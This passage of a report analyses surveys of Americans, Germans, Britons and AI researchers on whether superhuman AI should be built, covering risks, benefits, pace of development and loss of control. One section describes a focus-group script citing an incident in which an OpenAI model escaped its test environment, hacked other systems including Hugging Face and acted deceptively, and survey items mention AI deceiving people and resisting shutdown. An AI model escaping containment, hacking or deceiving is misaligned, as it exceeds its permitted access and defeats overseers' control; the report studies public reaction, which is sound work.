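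The test's design may also explain part of the gap. Two of the questions covered alarming abilities, deceiving people and resisting shutdown, and fewer than half of respondents knew that AI had either. A person who follows news about AI safety would get these questions right, but so would someone who knows little and assumes the worst of AI, so the score partly measures worry. Someone who answered ten of the other 14 questions correctly would be a high scorer with both of these right and a moderate scorer with both wrong. Bryson Gillette could check the effect by rescoring everyone without these two questions.

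Careless answers may partly explain why low scorers were less opposed than moderate scorers. People who click at random get low scores, and their answers about superhuman AI are random too. Suppose that the question about building it had five options, two of which counted as "not bought in", and that careful low scorers were as opposed as moderate scorers. Then 40% of careless low scorers and 64% of careful ones would be opposed. For the group's average to be 49%, about five in eight low scorers, or 9% of the whole sample, would have to be careless. That is a lot, but not absurd for a survey that drew partly on a panel. Careless answers would not explain the gap between moderate and high scorers.

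High scorers were also older and better educated. Nearly half were 55 or over, an age group that was more opposed to superhuman AI. A regression like the 2018 one could separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of age and education, but Bryson Gillette reported only simple comparisons. Knowledge probably goes with somewhat more opposition, but these figures don't show that teaching people about AI would turn them against it.

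### Reasons to build and reasons not to

After describing superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette asked people to rate six benefits as reasons to develop it and six risks as reasons not to. The table shows the share who called each a good reason.

| Benefit | Good reason to build | Risk | Good reason not to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
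| Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% | AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Competing with other countries | 59% | Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Ending disease, aging and death | 58% | Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Exploring and colonising space | 56% | AI improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | Transformation of human society and values | 61% |

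A majority accepted each reason for building superhuman AI and each reason against it. At least 33% must have accepted both scientific progress as a reason to build it and loss of control as a reason not to. These answers are consistent, because people who saw strong reasons on both sides could say that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is safe, as 34% did.

The ratings show which considerations people recognise, but not how much weight they give each one. High and low scorers on the knowledge test differed more over the risks than over the benefits. Among high scorers, 79% called extinction a good reason not to build superintelligence, compared with 48% of low scorers. That gap was 31 points, while the gap over scientific progress was 10 points. Of all respondents, 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to build it. Hardly anyone would accept human extinction in exchange for the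 benefits, so these people presumably thought it too unlikely to matter or misread the double negative.

Not everyone wants what superintelligence might offer. Curing diseases was the most popular reason for building expert-level AI, at 83%, but only 58% thought that ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI. Among high scorers, support fell from 91% to 55%. The two questions were also about different kinds of AI, but the more likely explanation is that many people want to be cured but don't want to live forever, or don't want everyone else to live forever.

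Some people object in principle to creating AI at all. Eom and colleagues found that 27% agreed it is wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, while 50% disagreed. 36% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given those benefits. At least a quarter had mixed expectations, since 59% expected AI to cross boundaries that should never be crossed and 66% expected it to let humanity push beyond its current limits.

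In 2018, people's support for high-level machine intelligence had a correlation of 0.69 with how good or bad they expected its long-run effect on humanity to be. The two answers therefore shared nearly half their variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48), far more than the 8% that demographic traits explained in Travis M.'s study of concern. This fits the common-sense idea that people oppose the technology because they expect harm, but people who already dislike AI may also predict harm to match. Support for high-level machine intelligence correlated almost as strongly with support for AI in general, which is consistent with the second explanation.

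In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, and just over half of that group were very concerned. But when people were asked to choose which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

Proof that a superintelligence will obey orders could reassure people who fear autonomous agents, but an obedient machine could make a malicious owner more dangerous. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who would presumably be giving the orders. Some of the 52% may have been thinking of today's scams and weapons rather than superintelligence. But in 2025, people rated concentrated power almost as highly as loss of control as a reason not to build superhuman AI.

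### In people's own words

People describing their views on AI in their own words seldom mention superintelligence first. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April. Asked how they felt about AI, a third gave answers the firm classed as "concerned but mixed", the largest group. Their most common worries were lack of regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. A few said, unprompted, that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it. When the interviewers quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI is an existential risk, several pointed out that Musk was building it too.

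People also combine worries that pollsters ask about separately. A 21-year-old New Yorker in Independent Center's *What Does Main Street Really Think About AI?* feared that "we will no longer be able to control it", then that elites would run it, and then asked what would happen if it became smarter than humans. A survey question that made her choose between misuse and rogue AI would record only one of these fears. Her answer also suggests that by "we" she may mean ordinary people more than humanity. Others have more personal worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night.

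Written comments can show a strength of feeling that multiple-choice answers don't. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies' survey of registered voters, dozens of written comments were negative and very few included anything positive. One parent wrote that ChatGPT had turned their daughter against her family. The institute did not formally code the comments, and people with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the responses are better evidence of how angry some voters are than of how common that anger is.

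Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show their reaction to each claim. In July, the script cited Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

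In August, Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, and people brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But the new script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the change. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and it did not state how many people took part.

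Participants also heard a script in favour of rapid progress, and many did not believe its claims about health, longevity, food and the economy. That need not conflict with the majorities who call such benefits good reasons to build superhuman AI, because someone can consider a cure for aging an excellent reason to build it and still doubt that it would deliver one. People find more modest claims easier to believe. In an early 2026 Annenberg survey, 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research.

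Participants in the July groups supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement.

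### Whether discussion changes their minds

The reaction to the Hugging Face story fits what Jain and Yank-Jacobs said about AI as an election issue, that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. Jain compared it to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the US ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning the ruling would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

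Explanation alone seems to have less effect. Travis M. gave 200 people a one-sentence definition of each of the 16 problems and gave 203 others a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence involved a billion copies of a mind smarter than any human, all working towards one goal, that could end all life on earth. Across the 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

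A live discussion had a clearer effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued developing it largely unimpeded.

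Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, a bigger change, because people chose from seven bands and the median can only move a whole band at a time. It moves as soon as a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89, 54 kept the same estimate, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered it.

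People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, which is too few to show a trend. Before the event, people's estimates did not differ significantly by how familiar they were with the subject, but afterwards those more familiar with it tended to give lower ones.

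The audience was not typical of the public, because they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote the study. Although the poll was anonymous, some people may have raised their estimates because they felt expected to. Also, 40 people answered only the first questionnaire, perhaps because they left unconvinced. Kestin and Soares asked how likely disaster was, not whether anyone should build superintelligence, so someone whose estimate rose from 50% to 70% may well have opposed building it both times.

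A deliberative poll deals with several of these weaknesses. Organisers recruit a cross-section of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue and question experts, and compare their answers with those of a control group that did not take part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States (and 273 controls) and 52 from Colorado (and 67 controls). It concerned a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about work, health care and housing, so it is not evidence about attitudes to superintelligence, but researchers could use the same design to study them. They would need more people, because with 202 participants and 273 controls the margin of error on a difference between the groups is about 9 points. Reducing it to 5 would take about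 770 people in each group.

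## How AI researchers and people in other countries answer

AI researchers have usually thought about advanced AI for much longer than the participants in any deliberative poll. They expect more benefit from machines that surpass humans than the public does, but many also see a real chance of catastrophe. People in other countries are harder to compare with Americans, because pollsters abroad have mostly asked about AI in general.

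### What researchers expect

AI Impacts, the project that catalogued American polls, also surveys researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 of them gave in October 2023. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Zhang and Dafoe used the same term for a much weaker machine. The survey's version is closer to superintelligence, although the definition doesn't specify how much better than human workers the machine must be.

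Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (the example given was human extinction). Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) were optimists who saw a serious risk. Among all respondents, 58% gave it at least that chance. That leaves about 25% of respondents who saw such a risk and were not optimists, or nearly four in five of the 32% who were not optimists.

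The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The mean was 9%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome.

Americans are far more pessimistic. In March 2026, only 17% told Blue Rose Research that AI more intelligent than humans would be beneficial. The gap is so wide that differences in wording probably don't explain all of it, though some of it may come from the two and a half years between the surveys.

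AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while their median for an extremely good one fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and summarized their answers in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

Critics doubt that the respondents are typical. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Mitchell had ignored an invitation to take part, and suspected that people with less email or a stronger wish to be heard, often junior researchers, were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates and that seniority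 made little difference to how likely people thought extremely bad outcomes were. These findings largely answer the point about junior researchers, but they don't rule out that people who were worried or enthusiastic about AI were more likely to reply, whatever their rank.

### A probability is not a vote

These figures don't show how many researchers want the machine to be built. That also depends on how much they value each outcome, and researchers can't object to building the machine when the question assumes it will exist.

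The probability that experts give to an outcome is easily mistaken for the share of experts who expect it. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that experts, on average, put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. A later German paper described this as a third of the experts considering the development bad or extremely bad, which is a very different finding. The average would be one in three if every expert gave a one-in-three chance, in which case none would be predicting a bad outcome, but also if a third were certain of disaster and the rest saw no danger.

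Questions about whether machines will surpass people have the same limitation. YouGov has asked Americans about twice a year since January 2021 which statement they most agree with, according to Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026). The choices include that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to become more intelligent than humans, and that they never will. People who hope for this and people who fear it could both choose the second statement, so the answers don't show whether people want it to happen.

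Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded, at least when it asks for dates. Their combined forecast in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Wording made less difference to the estimated chance of extinction. Grace and colleagues put three versions of that question to different respondents, and the medians were all 5% or 10%.

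O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all. They say this treats researchers as prophets and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The first criticism is fair, since expertise in building AI is not expertise in forecasting its effects. The second applies less to a survey in which 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

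### The speed researchers prefer

Grace and colleagues came closer to asking about approval when they asked which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. A few months earlier, the Sentience Institute had asked Americans about the speed of AI development.

| | AI researchers, October 2023 | US adults, May–July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
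| Prefer slower progress / AI is developing too fast | 35% | 49% |
| Prefer the current speed / about right | 27% | 30% |
| Prefer faster progress / too slow | 39% | 2.5% |
| Not sure | None reported | 19% |

Researchers were split almost evenly between wanting slower and faster AI progress, while hardly any Americans thought AI was too slow. The researchers were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. This should have made slowing down more attractive, since they didn't have to worry about a rival racing ahead, so the real gap between researchers and Americans may be wider than the table shows. But only 5% of researchers wanted progress to be "much slower" and 16% wanted it "much faster", so most preferred something near the existing pace.

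In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". They emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, 77% of them from people in universities or research organisations. Four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed, as reported in Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*.

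A researcher who is happy with the present speed of AI would also disagree with that statement, so disagreeing doesn't necessarily mean wanting AI slowed. The 29% is also hard to compare with the 5% of Americans who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible", because the researchers were judging AI of every kind and didn't have to choose between the statement and other options.

The 51% of researchers in the sample who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as fast as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the alignment of AI with human values as their main worry (5%, compared with 1%). Many Americans also expect companies to build superhuman AI, but oppose it.

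The study's comparison with the British public covers AI in general. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Less than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the public did. The two groups agreed on the three most common harms: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers worked in 92 countries, but those in Britain did not differ much from the rest.

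Only about 3% of researchers named existential risk in response to an open question about what one thing worried them most. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that existential risk gets too much attention. The figure depends partly on how they sorted the replies, because they counted "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately. A person can also think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about the misuse of AI, which is already happening. This may also be why superintelligence came low on the American list of worries.

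Other surveys also find that researchers tend to see both risks and benefits in AI. In one that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists perceived both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. In another, 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence chose between two priorities: 77% chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% chose pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. This is one of the few results on what researchers want rather than what they predict, though few people would reject an option that describes its own balance of risk and benefit as acceptable.

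Researchers seem less keen on letting the public decide. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the 4,260 replies, they want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning they are more willing to consult people about how to use AI than about what to develop. Whether to build superintelligence is an upstream decision, so this attitude is hard to reconcile with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which demands public buy-in.

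By late 2026, more researchers wanted AI development to slow down. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% had preferred slower AI progress. Frontier development is narrower than AI progress as a whole, so concern may have risen by less than the difference between these figures. Still, researchers were now much closer to the American public, 64% of whom said that AI was developing too fast in a poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October.

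Staff at the leading companies had made a more cautious request in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, so someone who wants full speed today could sign as a precaution. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agree, because nobody counted those who read the statement and declined.

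### Germans and experts on AI "more intelligent than humans"

The most direct comparison of experts and the public comes from Germany. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues wrote 71 statements about what AI might do or be in ten years. They recruited 1,100 members of the German public through a survey panel and 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, through their own networks and email. Each person rated 15 statements chosen at random.

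For each statement, people judged how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether they would consider it positive or negative if it came true. The last rating, which the study calls value, is close to asking whether people want the development. Brauner and colleagues asked about likelihood separately, so their results distinguish what people expect from what they want.

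All ratings run from −100 to +100. They are averages and not percentages of people.

| In ten years, AI … | Group | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more intelligent than humans | Experts | −5.9 | 15.7 | 11.8 | −3.9 |
| | Public | 17.6 | 49.0 | 4.8 | −22.3 |
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | Experts | 25.0 | 9.7 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| | Public | 29.5 | 43.3 | 10.2 | −14.6 |
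| can no longer be controlled by humans | Experts | −24.2 | 43.9 | −33.3 | −50.8 |
| | Public | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
| destroys humanity | Experts | −76.0 | 30.7 | −76.0 | −80.8 |
| | Public | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |

The public thought it fairly likely that AI would become more intelligent than humans, and saw this as somewhat undesirable. Experts thought it slightly unlikely and were close to neutral about whether it would be good. Both groups rated such an AI as more useful than useless, so the public's dislike doesn't come from thinking it would have no use.

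The experts' figures are imprecise because few experts rated each statement. Each participant rated 15 of the 71 statements, so an average of about 25 experts and 232 members of the public rated each one. If ratings of a single statement vary about as much as the study's value ratings do overall, the margin of error is about 24 points for an expert average and about 25 for the difference between the groups. The 18-point gap over "more intelligent than humans" could therefore be due to chance, though the 39-point gap over "ahead of humans in its abilities" probably isn't.

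Experts rated the second of these statements 28 points higher than the first, although they sound nearly the same. That difference could be chance too, but the wording may also matter, because "more intelligent" suggests a rival mind, whereas even a calculator is ahead of humans in one ability. The experts also answered in English and the public in German, which makes their answers harder to compare.

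Brauner and colleagues also estimated how each group's ratings of risk and benefit combine into its judgement of value:

- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit
- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

The experts' formula gives less weight to risk, which Brauner and colleagues regard as an important part of the disagreement, but this makes little difference to the predictions for AI more intelligent than humans. The public's formula predicts a value of −3.6 − 0.361 × 49.0 + 0.703 × 4.8 = −17.9, and the experts' predicts −5.8. Using the experts' perceptions of risk and benefit in the public's formula would raise its prediction to −1.0, while using the public's perceptions in the experts' formula would lower its prediction to −16.7. Experts and the public therefore seem to disagree much more about how dangerous and useful such a machine would be than about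 how much danger should count against it.

The ratings for loss of control fit this interpretation. Both groups disliked the idea about equally, at −50.8 and −45.8, but the public thought it likely and experts thought it unlikely.

Readers should be wary of the public's numbers, because Germans gave the destruction of humanity an average value of −43.4, milder than the −50.6 they gave AI that supervises our private life, and few people can have meant that. Most respondents saw at most one of the two statements, so they weren't ranking them against each other, and many may have found the first too absurd to take seriously. Respondents earned about one euro and typically finished in ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues accept that they measured quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements. Random clicking moves every average towards zero, so the real dislike of AI more intelligent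 than humans may be somewhat stronger than −22.

### Beyond the United States and Germany

British polling offers a closer match to the American questions about a ban. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025, 60% of British adults favoured banning the development of smarter-than-human AI, and 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Support for a ban was similar in the United States in 2023, at 63%, and in both countries more people supported requiring proof of safety than supported a ban. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence, so its results call for the same caution as other sponsored polls.

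The better-known surveys find that people in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America are optimistic about AI as they already know it. In 2024, Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban, educated and prosperous than the population, and the question concerned things like translation apps. People who like these products might still oppose superintelligence.

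The contrast between richer and poorer countries existed before ChatGPT. Kelley and colleagues (2021), whose study Brauner and colleagues summarise, surveyed more than 10,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. People in the developed countries mostly expressed worry or thought of AI as futuristic, while those in the developing countries were more enthusiastic. South Koreans stood out for stressing AI's usefulness. Respondents in all eight countries were unsure how AI would affect society.

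Enthusiasm for AI among Indians or Nigerians doesn't imply that they want superintelligence. Many Americans are optimistic about AI in general but not about AI more intelligent than humans, and there is no reason why only Americans would make that distinction. Enthusiasm in a poorer country may reflect hopes for better schools and clinics, which don't require superintelligence. Such a country might also have little say over a superintelligence built in California or Beijing, and questions about AI products don't cover that concern.

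Nationality may also matter less than these comparisons suggest. Brauner and colleagues cite a large cross-cultural study in which individual differences shaped people's views of AI more than culture did. In another study they cite, fear of AI was associated with neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and low mood, among both Chinese and German participants. A national average can also obscure a large minority who disagree, as it does in America.

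Brauner and colleagues allow anyone to translate and reuse their statements, so a pollster in Delhi or Lagos could ask people to rate AI that is "more intelligent than humans" for likelihood, risk, benefit and value. To compare the answers with those from Germany, the pollster would have to check that the local word for "intelligent" covers the same abilities. In some languages it might suggest wisdom or good judgement as well as quick thinking, and people might reasonably be more willing to welcome a wise machine than one that is only clever.
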